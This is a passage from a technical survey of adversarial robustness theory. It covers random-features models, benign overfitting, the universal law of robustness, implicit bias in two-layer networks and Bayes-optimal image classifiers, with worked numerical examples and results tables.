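1. **Linearise the attack.** The network is piecewise linear, and the attack switches few features on or off. The worst error is therefore close to the error before the attack plus ε times the slope of the network at x.
2. **Replace the slope by a constant.** The slope is almost the same at nearly every input. Its square is roughly (‖Wᵀθ‖₂² + ‖θ‖₂²)/4, where W is the matrix with rows wⱼ. The first term comes from the linear part of the features and the second from their kinks.
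3. **Replace the features by Gaussian ones.** Each feature is the sum of a linear part, wⱼ·x/2, and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Swapping the remainders for independent normal variables with standard deviation 0.30 doesn't change the limiting risk. This Gaussian equivalence turns the network into a linear model with noisy features, and the min-max theorem then reduces training to a problem with five unknown numbers.

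Without an attacker, the test error peaks at N = n, then falls to its minimum as N/n goes to infinity. With an attacker, more features often raise the robust risk. For n = 3d and no label noise, Hassani and Javanmard found that this risk was lowest at a finite N above n for budgets up to 0.5. With a label-noise variance of 0.5, they report this pattern only for budgets up to 0.05. For budgets of 1 or more, the risk rose as soon as features were added, peaked at some N above n and then fell, but stayed above the risk of predicting zero for every input. Gradient descent with d = 100 and n = 300 matched the theory closely.

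More data did not remove the harm. Under a budget of 0.1, the risk in one setting rose with N/n across the whole plotted range when n was 100d or 1,000d. In another setting, the best N was below n once n reached 10d. One likely reason is that when n = 1,000d, a network with a tenth as many features as examples already has 100 features per input coordinate, which is plenty for representing a linear rule.

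Predicting zero is a harder baseline to beat than it sounds. With a budget of 1, the attacker can change β·x by a full standard deviation, so even knowing β helps little. Without label noise, the best rescaled copy of the true rule has a robust risk of 0.90, against 1 for predicting zero. With a noise variance of 0.5, its advantage is below 0.1%, and for budgets above about 1.25, predicting zero is the best linear rule at any noise level. When the best possible advantage is this small or absent, a model trained on a finite sample can hardly avoid doing worse than predicting zero.

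These curves test overparameterisation cleanly because only N changes, though they use squared error instead of classification error. The inputs are equally concentrated at every point on a curve, so concentration of measure can't explain why the risk rises. Concentration does make the slope nearly constant in the second step, but the size of that slope depends on the trained weights. Label noise makes large N harmful at smaller budgets, but the risk also rises without it. The remainders in the third step may contribute to the rise, since they act as noise in the features even when the labels are exact.

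### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Some attacks in the regression model change the right answer, because moving x along β changes β·x. The consistent attacks of Vilucchio and colleagues leave the true score unchanged, which rules out such moves. If the true score is w⋆·x and the learned weight vector is w, a consistent l2 attack can change the classifier's answer exactly when ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|, where w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to w⋆.

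The consistent robust error includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. A second measure, the consistent boundary error, counts only the inputs that a consistent attack turns from right to wrong. Therefore

consistent robust error = standard error + consistent boundary error,

and the two consistent measures can move in opposite directions if the standard error changes enough.

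In the latent-variable model, the label is the sign of w⋆·z, where z contains d hidden normal variables, rescaled here to have variance 1. The classifier's input is N features instead of z. When N is greater than d, the first d features are the hidden variables plus noise of variance d/N, and the others are pure noise of the same variance. The attacker perturbs z, so adding features does not give the attacker more coordinates to change. Earlier universality results connect models of this kind to two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer.

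Vilucchio and colleagues trained linear classifiers adversarially on these features and tuned both the ridge penalty (an l2 penalty on the weights) and the training budget. As N/n grew over a finite range, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed level or rose slightly. The consistent robust error fell, and fell faster with more data.

The averaging classifier, which is simple enough to work out by hand, shows the same trends. The table gives its errors for n = 2d and an l2 budget of 1, in the limit of large d.

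| Features per hidden variable (N/d) | Standard error | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Ordinary robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 23.2% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 28.8% | 27.1% | 56.0% | 67.2% |
| 16 | 25.0% | 29.9% | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Infinitely many | 23.1% | 31.4% | 54.5% | 70.1% |

Extra features make the first d features less noisy, so the classifier learns the true direction better and its standard error falls. But the noise also spreads out the classifier's scores in a way the attacker cannot control, so as it shrinks, the same attack moves the score by more standard deviations. For an ordinary attack, this shift rises from 0.71 at N = d to 1 in the limit. With a budget of 0.5, the gain in accuracy outweighs this effect, and the ordinary robust error falls from 50.2% to 46.3%. In this example, the direction of the trend depends on the budget as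 well as the measure. The changing quality of the features explains the trend without memorised noise or concentration of measure.

Vilucchio and colleagues also state that both consistent measures eventually reverse. In their formulas, the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls as N/d goes to infinity with n/d fixed. This result is doubtful because it relies on the correlation between the learned and true scores shrinking like √(d/N), which would push the standard error towards 50%. But under a very strong ridge penalty, their logistic regression becomes the averaging classifier, whose correlation tends to 0.75. Their equation for the correlation appears to lack a factor of √(N/d). With that factor restored, the correlation no longer vanishes and the argument for a reversal fails.

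The finite-range trends have better support. One check used a two-layer network with 256 hidden units instead of the linear classifier, kept d at 1,000 and raised the number of features from 1,000 to 16,000. The ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error rose, while the consistent robust error fell. The network had at least 256,000 weights and was trained on at most 4,000 examples, so it was heavily overparameterised throughout by the N/n definition.

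They also used MNIST images of 0s and 1s and Fashion-MNIST images of sandals and ankle boots. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the sample size. These experiments differ from ordinary image classification because the hidden variables were 784 random features of each image, a linear classifier trained on those features supplied the labels, and the attacker changed the features instead of the pixels.

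### Harm from fitting every example

Extra weights also let a model interpolate the training data. Donhauser and colleagues asked whether interpolation harms robustness even when the labels contain no noise. They compared ridge regression, which does not fit the training examples exactly, with the smallest weight vector that does. The true weight vector has length 1. The attacks are consistent, so the true rule has a robust risk of zero.

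Let p be the error in the learned weights along the true direction and q the length of their perpendicular part. The robust risk is

p² + (1 + ε²)q² + ε√(8/π) · q√(p² + q²).

The standard risk, p² + q², weights the two errors equally, but an attack increases the weight on q. A ridge penalty reduces q and increases p. For d = 2n and ε = 0.4, their formulas give the interpolating solution a standard risk of 0.50 and a robust risk of 0.77. The best ridge penalty raises the standard risk to 0.52 and lowers the robust risk to 0.75. The gain is small, but the interpolating solution gets worse as d/n grows. At d = 8n its robust risk is 1.09, higher than the risk of 1 from predicting zero.

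The same paper found that interpolation harmed classification under l-infinity attacks when only one true weight was non-zero. With d = 8n, weakening the ridge penalty further once the model fitted every attacked training example raised both the standard and the robust error. Stopping gradient descent early and strengthening the penalty both helped. The pattern persisted when the training attacks were consistent, meaning that they did not push examples across the true boundary, so such crossings did not cause it.

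Donhauser and colleagues suggest that the interpolating classifier spreads its weight over more coordinates because it has to raise the margin of even the hardest example. A penalised classifier can raise the average margin and keep fewer large weights. Their simulations support this explanation, but they have not proved it. In one experiment, flipping some training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalised classifier, because it could no longer fit every attacked example. A well-chosen ridge penalty still gave a lower robust error. These results are caused by which of the many possible solutions training selects, not by label noise or concentration of measure.

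*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) attributes adversarial vulnerability to fitted label noise. Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts fresh inputs almost as well as possible. This can happen in linear regression when the inputs have many weak coordinates. The smallest interpolating weight vector uses those coordinates to absorb the label noise. Fresh inputs are nearly perpendicular to the part of the weight vector that absorbs the noise, but an attacker can move an input directly along it.

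Suppose 10,000 examples have label-noise variance 1, one useful coordinate with variance 1 and true weight 1, and a million irrelevant coordinates with variance 0.001 each. The irrelevant part of each input has a squared length of about 1,000. Fitting the noise in one label therefore adds about 1/1,000 to the squared length of the weight vector, and fitting the noise in all 10,000 labels adds about 10. The standard risk is about 0.02, but allowing perturbations of l2 norm up to 1 raises it to more than 10. The true rule has a risk of 1 under the same attack.

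Hao and Zhang prove that, under suitable conditions and for any fixed perturbation budget, the standard risk tends to zero as n grows while the adversarial risk goes to infinity. They extend this to wide two-layer networks in a regime where training barely changes the weights. High-dimensional geometry contributes by making fresh inputs nearly perpendicular to the fitted label noise, so the noise has little effect on the standard risk. If the labels have no noise, the interpolating weights are a projection of the true ones, so they can't be longer and the adversarial risk does not go to infinity.

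Extra irrelevant coordinates do not always make matters worse. In the example, having ten million of them instead of one million would reduce the noise contribution to the squared length from about 10 to about 1, because the model could fit each example's noise across more coordinates. But it would also shrink the useful weight to about half its true value. Hao and Zhang prove a similar conflict for a broad class of input distributions, where no ridge penalty gives both a standard risk close to that of the interpolating solution and a bounded adversarial risk.

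These results concern particular solutions, but Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a lower bound on error under attack for every method that interpolates, whatever its architecture or number of weights. In their setting, the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube and the true function is smooth. An attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training example, where an interpolating function reproduces the noisy label. The extra error compared with the best non-interpolating method is of the order of the expected largest squared noise among the training examples within the attacker's reach.

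If the attacker can rarely reach a training example, this added risk is of order nε^d, roughly the expected number of examples within reach. Once that number is about 1, the risk no longer tends to zero as n grows, and for larger numbers it grows like log(nε^d). More data can therefore make an interpolating method less robust at a fixed attack radius ε. A method can avoid the added risk if it is allowed to miss each training label by a suitable multiple of √(log n).

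In a one-dimensional simulation with 80 examples, Peng and Yang compared a standard smoothing method with an interpolating version that has the same optimal rate for standard risk. Without an attack, the median error was 0.072 for the standard method and 0.093 for the interpolating one. With an attack budget of 0.05 on inputs between −2 and 2, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827.

In this setting, higher input dimension makes the model less vulnerable. With 10,000 training inputs drawn uniformly from the unit square, a typical point has about four training examples within an l-infinity distance of 0.01. In ten dimensions, the expected number is about 10⁻¹³. Peng and Yang conclude that neural networks that interpolate can't achieve optimal robustness, but if inputs with thousands of coordinates were spread uniformly over the cube, the loss of robustness they identify would be negligible for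 small perturbations. Their bound could matter for photographs only if photographs are much closer together than uniform points would be.

### Why the results point in different directions

Fitting noise is less harmful in classification than in regression. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) study two-class mixtures in which a small fraction of labels are wrong. They train a linear classifier adversarially until it fits every label, including the wrong ones. As d grows with n fixed, the classifier's robust error under l2 attacks still approaches the fraction of wrong labels if ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4) and no faster than √d.

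In regression, the damage from an attack grows with the length of the weight vector, and fitting noise makes that vector longer. A linear classifier's error does not depend on that length, so under l2 attacks fitted noise can do harm only by reducing the weight vector's alignment with μ. If the class means move apart fast enough as d grows, the separation outweighs the lost alignment. In simulations with 50 examples and 10% wrong labels, the robust error fell steadily towards 10% as d grew when ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.3, but fell and then rose when ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.2. Since the Bayes-optimal problem also becomes easier as the means separate, these simulations don't isolate the effect of extra weights.

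Robust error also depends on which variables the attacker can change. In the latent-variable example, when N/d is very large, an attack on the hidden variables moves the averaging classifier's score by 1 standard deviation. An attack on the features themselves with the same budget would move it by 1.2, raising the ordinary robust error from 70% to 78%. At N = d the two attacks are equally strong. Extra features will therefore appear more harmful in a paper where the attacker can change every feature than in one where the set of attacked variables stays fixed.

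Regularisation may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Vilucchio and colleagues tuned a ridge penalty at each model size and found at most a mild rise in the ordinary robust error. Hassani and Javanmard used no penalty and found much larger effects. Donhauser and colleagues point out that adversarial training in regression acts somewhat like a ridge penalty, but the strength of this implicit penalty depends on the attack budget and does not adapt to N. The random-features curves therefore show the effect of adding weights with the rest of training fixed, and a separately tuned penalty might reduce the harm.

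## The proof that smooth fitting needs extra parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) showed in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, on concentrated data with noisy labels, a model that fits the noise can be smooth only if it has many more weights than training examples. Their proof relies on concentration of measure. Their conclusion is almost the opposite of the result for the random-features model, where extra weights often raised the error under attack.

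A smooth model here is one with a small Lipschitz constant L, so an l2 attack with budget ε can change its output by at most Lε.

### The law and its assumptions

Bubeck and Sellke scale the inputs so that a typical one has length about 1. A Gaussian cloud then has noise level 1/√d in each coordinate. They make three main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which they define through functions instead of sets. For some constant c, every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres qualify, and so do mixtures of a few such distributions.
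- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. Even the best possible prediction from x has a mean squared error of v > 0.
- The model has N weights of bounded size (at most polynomial in n and d), and a small change in the weights changes the output only slightly.

If the model's mean squared error on the training set is v − γ, which is below the noise level by γ, then with high probability

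L ≥ (γ/√v) · √(nd/N), up to constants and logarithms.

Fitting n labels takes about n weights, and at N = n the bound on L is of order √d. Keeping L constant as d grows takes about nd weights, d times as many. If 10% of ±1 labels are wrong at random, v is at least 0.36, so a model that interpolates such labels has a training error well below the noise level.

The limit on the size of the weights is necessary in general, because a single unbounded weight could index a huge catalogue of functions. Bubeck and Sellke used this idea to build a three-layer network that violates the law with one adjustable weight. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the law without the limit, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units. Each unit puts a crease in the function, and the slope of a function with Lipschitz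 constant L can jump by at most 2L at a crease. Any smooth network of this kind can therefore be rewritten with bounded weights.

### How the number of weights enters the proof

1. **Fitting below the noise level means matching the noise.** Write each label as the best possible prediction plus a noise term zᵢ. If the training error is v − γ, the average of f(xᵢ)zᵢ over the training set is almost certainly at least γ/4.
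2. **A single smooth function is unlikely to match it.** On concentrated data, f(x) stays within about L/√d of its mean. The mean contributes almost nothing to the average, because the noise terms cancel. The match has to come from the small deviations, and for a function chosen before seeing the data this has probability at most 2 exp(−γ²nd/(10⁴cL²)).
3. **A large model offers many functions to try.** A fine grid over N bounded weights represents the whole class with about exp(N × a logarithmic factor) functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most their number times the probability in step 2. This is practically zero unless N is at least of order γ²nd/L², apart from the logarithm, and rearranging gives the law.

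For a mixture, the deviations in step 2 are measured from the mean of f on each component.

The third step counts the functions that the model can represent and ignores how training chooses among them. Compressing a large trained network into a small one therefore doesn't avoid the law. The relevant N is the size of the small network, and the size of the original contributes only a logarithmic factor.

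### A numerical case

If n = 50,000 inputs are drawn from one Gaussian cloud with d = 3,072, and a random half are labelled +1 and the rest −1, a fixed L-Lipschitz function with mean zero or less reaches +1 on a given input with probability at most exp(−d/(2L²)). The same bound applies to a function with positive mean reaching −1. Any fixed L-Lipschitz function therefore fits all the labels with probability at most exp(−nd/(4L²)).

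A network that stores N weights in 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16N) functions. With one weight per example, the union bound rules out a fit with a Lipschitz constant L below about 8.3. But the closest two inputs are about 1.3 apart, so some function with L of about 1.6 fits every label. To represent a function that smooth, the network needs at least 1.4 million weights, or 27 per example.

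Bubeck and Sellke also give a construction that achieves a constant L. It places a bump at each training input, with its height set by the label, and stores n(d + 1) numbers. In this example that is 154 million, over a hundred times the lower bound. The construction and the lower bound have the same growth in n and d, but different constants.

The constants in the general theorem are much weaker. Peter (2026) works them all out in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, without trying to optimise them. For one weight per example and d = 3,072, Peter's lower bound on L is at most 0.055, which is too small to be useful because fitting opposite labels on two typical inputs already requires an L of 1.4. Peter also extends the law to heavier-tailed distributions, uneven mixtures, models with several outputs and inputs that depend on one another.

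### Estimates for photographs

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. There, adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they estimated nd at one to ten million. The older rule of one weight per example gives about 60,000.

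For ImageNet, with 14 million images, they estimated that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion weights. The robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion highly speculative. The theorem concerns training error and l2 smoothness, while the experiments measured test accuracy under l-infinity attacks. The ImageNet figure also depends heavily on the effective dimension. They assume one in the thousands but cite a published estimate of about 40, which would make nd only 560 million, within the range of existing networks' parameter counts. However, they warn that such estimates may not be the right ones to use, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had a higher dimension.

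### A small Lipschitz constant is not a low robust error

The bump construction fits every training label and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it cannot classify new inputs. A new input is typically 1.41 away from every training input and the bumps have radius 1, so the output is almost always zero. Any very smooth function has a similar problem on a single concentrated cloud, because its output barely varies there. With L = 2 and d = 3,072, the standard deviation of its output on new inputs is at most 0.036. On a mixture, a smooth function can take a different value on each cloud, but only if the clouds are far enough apart.

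In the Gaussian mixture with ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and σ = 1, the class centres are only 6/√d apart after the inputs are rescaled to length about 1. A score that rises from −1 at one centre to +1 at the other needs a Lipschitz constant of at least √d/3. Apart from constants and logarithms, the law allows a constant of this size once N reaches about 9n, whatever the dimension. Hassani and Javanmard make a related point about data on the unit sphere, where the relevant attack budgets are of order 1/√d. Smooth fitting that resists such attacks requires only that N be at least proportional to n.

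The Lipschitz constant of a score is also a poor measure for classifiers, because multiplying the score by ten multiplies L by ten without changing any prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite class of classifiers, they define N as the logarithm of the number of classifiers and assume N is at least n. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest test error in the class, the average distance to its decision boundary is at most of order √(N/(nd)).

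Concentration also limits how informative this version is. The signed distance to the boundary has Lipschitz constant 1, so on a single cloud it varies by only about 1/√d. If the average distance is much larger than that, nearly all inputs are on the same side of the boundary, and the classifier gives them the same answer. The result is more informative for well-separated mixtures, and von Berg and colleagues say it extends to them.

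They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy, and found that the average distance rose with width and then levelled off. This is compatible with the law but does not test it, because the actual distance need not rise when its upper bound rises with N.

According to the law, having enough weights is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-features models stay non-robust at every size, while some networks whose weights barely move during training become robust once N reaches about nd.

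### A robust model need not fit the noise

The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard question why a robust model should fit the training data so closely. The model may do better if it gives up some accuracy on the training points to gain accuracy in the regions around them. A model with fewer weights than examples can have a small Lipschitz constant if it leaves some labels unfitted.

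The Gaussian mixture supports their objection. Its best classifier under l2 attacks is linear and has only d weights. With 10,000 examples and d = 1,000, that is 1,000 weights, whereas nd is ten million. If some training labels are wrong, this classifier's predictions differ from most of those labels, but this doesn't make it less robust.

Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that stopping training when the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. The law therefore supports the claim that if training fits the noise, a larger model can do so more smoothly, but not the broader claim that robustness needs overparameterisation. This runs against the idea that concentration makes larger models more vulnerable, because here concentration raises the minimum Lipschitz constant and extra weights lower it.

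### Without concentration

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) removed the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. They proved that, for any data distribution in a ball of radius 1, fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant L of at least order γ√(n/N). The factor d disappears because, without concentration, the function can vary by about L across typical inputs instead of L/√d, which makes the noise easier to match.

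They conclude that a number of weights proportional to n may be enough for smooth fitting, and note that networks with about a million weights can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound does not prove that fewer weights suffice, and on isoperimetric data the stronger bound still holds.

The second bound does not depend on N, so adding weights cannot lower it. Every function that fits the data below the noise level must have L of at least order γn^(1/d), because with enough data some inputs with different noise must lie close together. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 3.0 in 10 dimensions and 1.01 in 784, so the bound matters only when the effective dimension is low.

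### From smooth fitting to robust test error

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalisation, meaning whether low error under attack on the training set implies low error under attack on new data. *Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, replacing the ordinary loss with the loss under attack leaves the n^(1/d) rate unchanged. For functions that have a small loss, the rate depends on the attack budget. Once the budget is well above n^(−1/d), roughly the distance between neighbouring inputs, more data no longer raises the lower bound on L. These bounds do not involve N, so they don't show whether larger models generalise more robustly.

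Mandal and colleagues also measured smoothness on MNIST. They trained 100 convolutional networks, varying N from about 25,000 to 2.4 million and n from 1,000 to 10,000, and stopped each run once test loss had not improved for ten epochs. They estimated L from below using the steepest slope between any two training images. This estimate grew roughly as n^0.16 · N^0.03, whereas the law's lower bound scales as n^0.5 · N^(−0.5). They found the growth with n closer to Wu and colleagues' rate, which is n^0.1 if MNIST's effective dimension is taken as 10.

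This is weak evidence against the law, because the law limits how smooth a fit can be but does not predict how smooth a trained network will be. The measurement could also hide an effect of N. The researchers squashed the outputs to between −1 and 1, so the slope between two images can't exceed 2 divided by their distance. If a network separates the classes confidently, the closest pair of images with different labels largely determines the estimate. Adding weights leaves that distance unchanged, while adding images tends to shrink it, which would make the estimate grow slowly with n even if the true Lipschitz constant behaved differently.

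## Vulnerability that comes from the solution training selects

Even with ten training examples per weight, using the maximum-margin solution instead of simple averaging roughly doubled a linear classifier's l2 robust error. The effect can be much larger in networks with a hidden layer. Training can select a fragile network even when data are plentiful and a robust network of the same kind fits the data just as well.

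Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data, even though the loss does not require it. For example, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that linear classifiers converge to the maximum-margin direction under l-infinity adversarial training.

A similar result holds for two-layer ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs max(w·x + b, 0) and the second layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs. Once the training loss is small enough, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of squared weights while keeping every training margin at least 1. The smallest such weights put the boundary as far as possible from the training inputs in a linear classifier, but not necessarily in a two-layer network.

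### Many clusters and one cheap solution

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, used this result to study a Gaussian mixture with k clouds instead of two. The cloud centres lie at distance √d from the origin, in nearly perpendicular directions. The noise level σ is at most 1. Every cloud has a fixed label, and each label applies to a substantial share of the clouds. The training set has at least k(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cloud.

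A robust network for these data has one hidden neuron per cloud, with a threshold that keeps the neuron off for inputs from other clouds. Near a typical input only one neuron is active, so the output changes only with movement in the direction of that neuron's cloud centre. Frei and colleagues proved that changing this network's answer takes an l2 perturbation larger than √d/8. They also proved that every network to which gradient flow can converge classifies almost all fresh inputs correctly, yet changes its answer under a perturbation of order √(d/k).

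The trained network is fragile because its neurons respond to all the clouds of a class at once. An attacker can move the input slightly away from every centre of its own class and towards every centre of the other class. The combined effect on the output grows in proportion to k, but the length of the perturbation grows only as √k because the centres are perpendicular.

Suppose the data has d = 10,000 dimensions and 25 clouds with each label. The centres have length 100 and are 141 apart. A network with one averaging neuron per class misclassifies a typical input after it is shifted by 2 along each of the 50 centres, a total distance of 14. The most robust networks withstand shifts of about 71, half the distance between two centres. With k clouds in total, the two distances are √(d/k) and √(d/2). They are equal when k = 2, so a mixture with one cloud per class cannot show this gap.

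Averaging also needs smaller weights. If we ignore noise and thresholds, two averaging neurons can reach a margin of 1 on all 50 clouds with a fifth of the squared weight norm that 50 separate neurons need. The theorem of Frei and colleagues is more general than this comparison because it covers every stationary point, not just the network with the smallest weights.

The result also holds for any number of hidden neurons. Bubeck and Sellke showed that a smooth fit to noisy labels requires many weights, but here adding weights does not stop training from selecting a fragile solution. More data of the same kind does not help either, at least up to sample sizes that grow faster than any power of d. The training examples do contain enough information for a robust classifier. When σ = 1/√d, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example withstands perturbations of order √d.

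Both networks classify the same concentrated clouds, so concentration of measure cannot explain why one is five times easier to attack. Concentration still determines how errors spread. With σ = 1, the averaging network's errors within each cloud nearly form a half-space 14 noise standard deviations from the centre. Its standard error is about 10⁻⁴⁵, from which the isoperimetric formula correctly gives a robust error of about 50% at a perturbation budget of 14. The robust network has an even lower standard error, but the difference is too small for any test set to detect.

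The proof requires the clouds to be very well separated. With ten clouds and σ = 1, d must be about 50 million, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular. With σ = 1/√d, the conditions allow nine clouds at d = 3,072. They also make the classes linearly separable. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clouds than the proof allows.

### Feature averaging and two ways to avoid it

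Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent reaches the averaging solution itself. They assume exactly perpendicular centres, σ = 1, a fixed second layer and very small initial weights. After a finite number of steps, each neuron's weight vector is close to a multiple of the sum of its class's centres. They also assume that d is at least of order k¹⁰ and n at least of order k⁷, which they say may be more than necessary.

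More detailed labels remove the problem in this setting. Li and colleagues trained a network to identify the cloud that each input came from, then combined its outputs into the original two classes. They proved that each neuron now learns the centre of a single cloud and that the combined classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. Some networks identify every cloud correctly and remain fragile, but gradient descent avoids them, so its implicit bias helps robustness here.

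Li and colleagues tested the remedy on two-class versions of MNIST (odd and even digits) and CIFAR-10 (two groups of five classes). On both, deep networks trained with all ten original labels resisted l2 attacks on the two-class task better than networks trained with two. This supports the theory, but extra labels could also improve robustness in other ways. Averaging over merged classes can't fully explain why image classifiers are vulnerable, since networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 labels are still easy to fool.

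*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) kept the two labels and changed the activation. Each neuron outputs max(w·x, 0)^p / ‖w‖₂^(p−1), which is an ordinary ReLU without a threshold when p = 1. Larger values of p reduce the output when the input and the weight vector point in different directions.

This matters for the attack as well as for training. In the example with 50 clouds, even a ReLU network with one neuron per cloud and no thresholds withstands a shift of only about 20. The attacker can give the input a small overlap with each of the 25 opposing centres, and the network adds these overlaps up. With p = 2 or more, small overlaps count for much less, and the same arrangement of neurons withstands a shift of about 71.

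Early in training from small weights, a neuron mostly changes direction. When p = 1, all the clouds that activate it pull on it equally, so it turns towards their average. When p is 3 or more, clouds that are closer in angle pull harder, and the neuron tends to settle on one of them. Min and Vidal proved parts of this account for a training set made up of the exact centres. They conjectured convergence to the two solutions, and Li and colleagues proved the p = 1 case in a similar setting.

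In simulations with ten clouds in d = 1,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal's networks of 2,000 hidden neurons learned only the two class averages when p = 1, but all ten centres when p = 3. On the task of classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, larger values of p also made networks more robust to l-infinity attacks and slightly improved standard accuracy. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory's explanation does not apply directly.

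### Trained networks compared with a known optimum

Nobody knows the best possible classifier for photographs, but Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic images for which it can be computed. They fitted a mixture of many Gaussians to each class of real images, with each Gaussian spread out in a few directions and narrow in all the others. They drew new training and test images from these mixtures. Both class densities have a formula, so it is possible to compute the classifier with the lowest error on unperturbed images, which picks the class with the higher density.

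Richardson and Weiss made 12 face tasks, such as smiling or not smiling, and three tasks with pairs of digits. In the symmetric version, every Gaussian has the same small noise in its narrow directions, and the optimal classifier is hard to fool. They proved that as this noise vanishes, the distance from almost every input to the boundary is at least half the smallest distance between the two classes' flat surfaces. The input dimension does not appear in this bound.

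They then trained convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM), which are trained to have a large margin. The linear SVM uses a flat boundary, and the RBF SVM compares inputs by a Gaussian measure of similarity. The table gives the average l2 perturbation needed for a successful attack on some of the symmetric tasks. On faces, a change below 1.5 is almost invisible, and a change of about 3 is obvious.

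| Task | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.73 |

The convolutional networks were 98% to 100% accurate on all 15 tasks, but all were easier to fool than the optimal classifier. Training on up to a million images did not significantly improve their robustness, nor did adding filters or layers. The RBF SVM trained on the same data was much more robust, though it was less accurate on most of the face tasks (86% at worst). So the geometry of these images did not make the vulnerability unavoidable, and a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. The experiment does not show which feature of the networks' training was responsible.

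Richardson and Weiss also tested a plain mixture of two Gaussians centred on two face images, with d = 49,152. The optimal classifier was again robust, but a convolutional network trained on samples from the mixture was not.

The asymmetric version adds one broad Gaussian to each class. This reduced the perturbation needed to fool the optimal classifier from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces, and from 3.0 to 0.5 for the digits 0 and 6. When one class is very narrow in some direction and the other is broad, a tiny step in that direction takes an input out of the narrow class's typical range, and the broad class becomes more likely.

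The classifier in the asymmetric result is optimal for standard error, so the result does not show that every classifier must be fragile. For example, suppose two equally common one-dimensional classes are both centred at 0, with standard deviations 0.01 and 1. The rule with the lowest standard error assigns inputs within 0.03 of zero to the narrow class. Its standard error is 1.3%, but attacks that move inputs by up to 0.05 raise its error to 53%. Moving the boundary to 0.08 raises the standard error to 3.2% but lowers the robust error to 5.3%, so most of the first rule's robust error is avoidable.

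On real face images and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the convolutional networks were again easier to fool than the RBF SVMs. On CIFAR-10, however, the SVMs' standard accuracy was on average 7% lower. Without a known optimum, we can't tell how much of the networks' vulnerability was avoidable.

### Networks with random weights

Other proofs concern untrained networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that for any fixed input x, most random choices of weights give a network whose answer changes within a distance ‖x‖₂/√d of x, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

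If a linear classifier has a random weight vector w of length 1, w is nearly perpendicular to the input x, so the score w·x typically has magnitude about ‖x‖₂/√d, where d is the input dimension. Moving x by that distance straight towards the decision boundary brings the score to zero. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3072 and the distance is about 1.8% of ‖x‖₂.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that random ReLU networks of fixed depth are almost linear near x, so the same attack works. The perturbation is again of order ‖x‖₂/√d regardless of width, although the proof requires that the narrowest layer not be too small compared with the logarithm of the widest. If depth instead grows as a suitable power of d, a random network computes an almost constant function and is unlikely to have adversarial examples.

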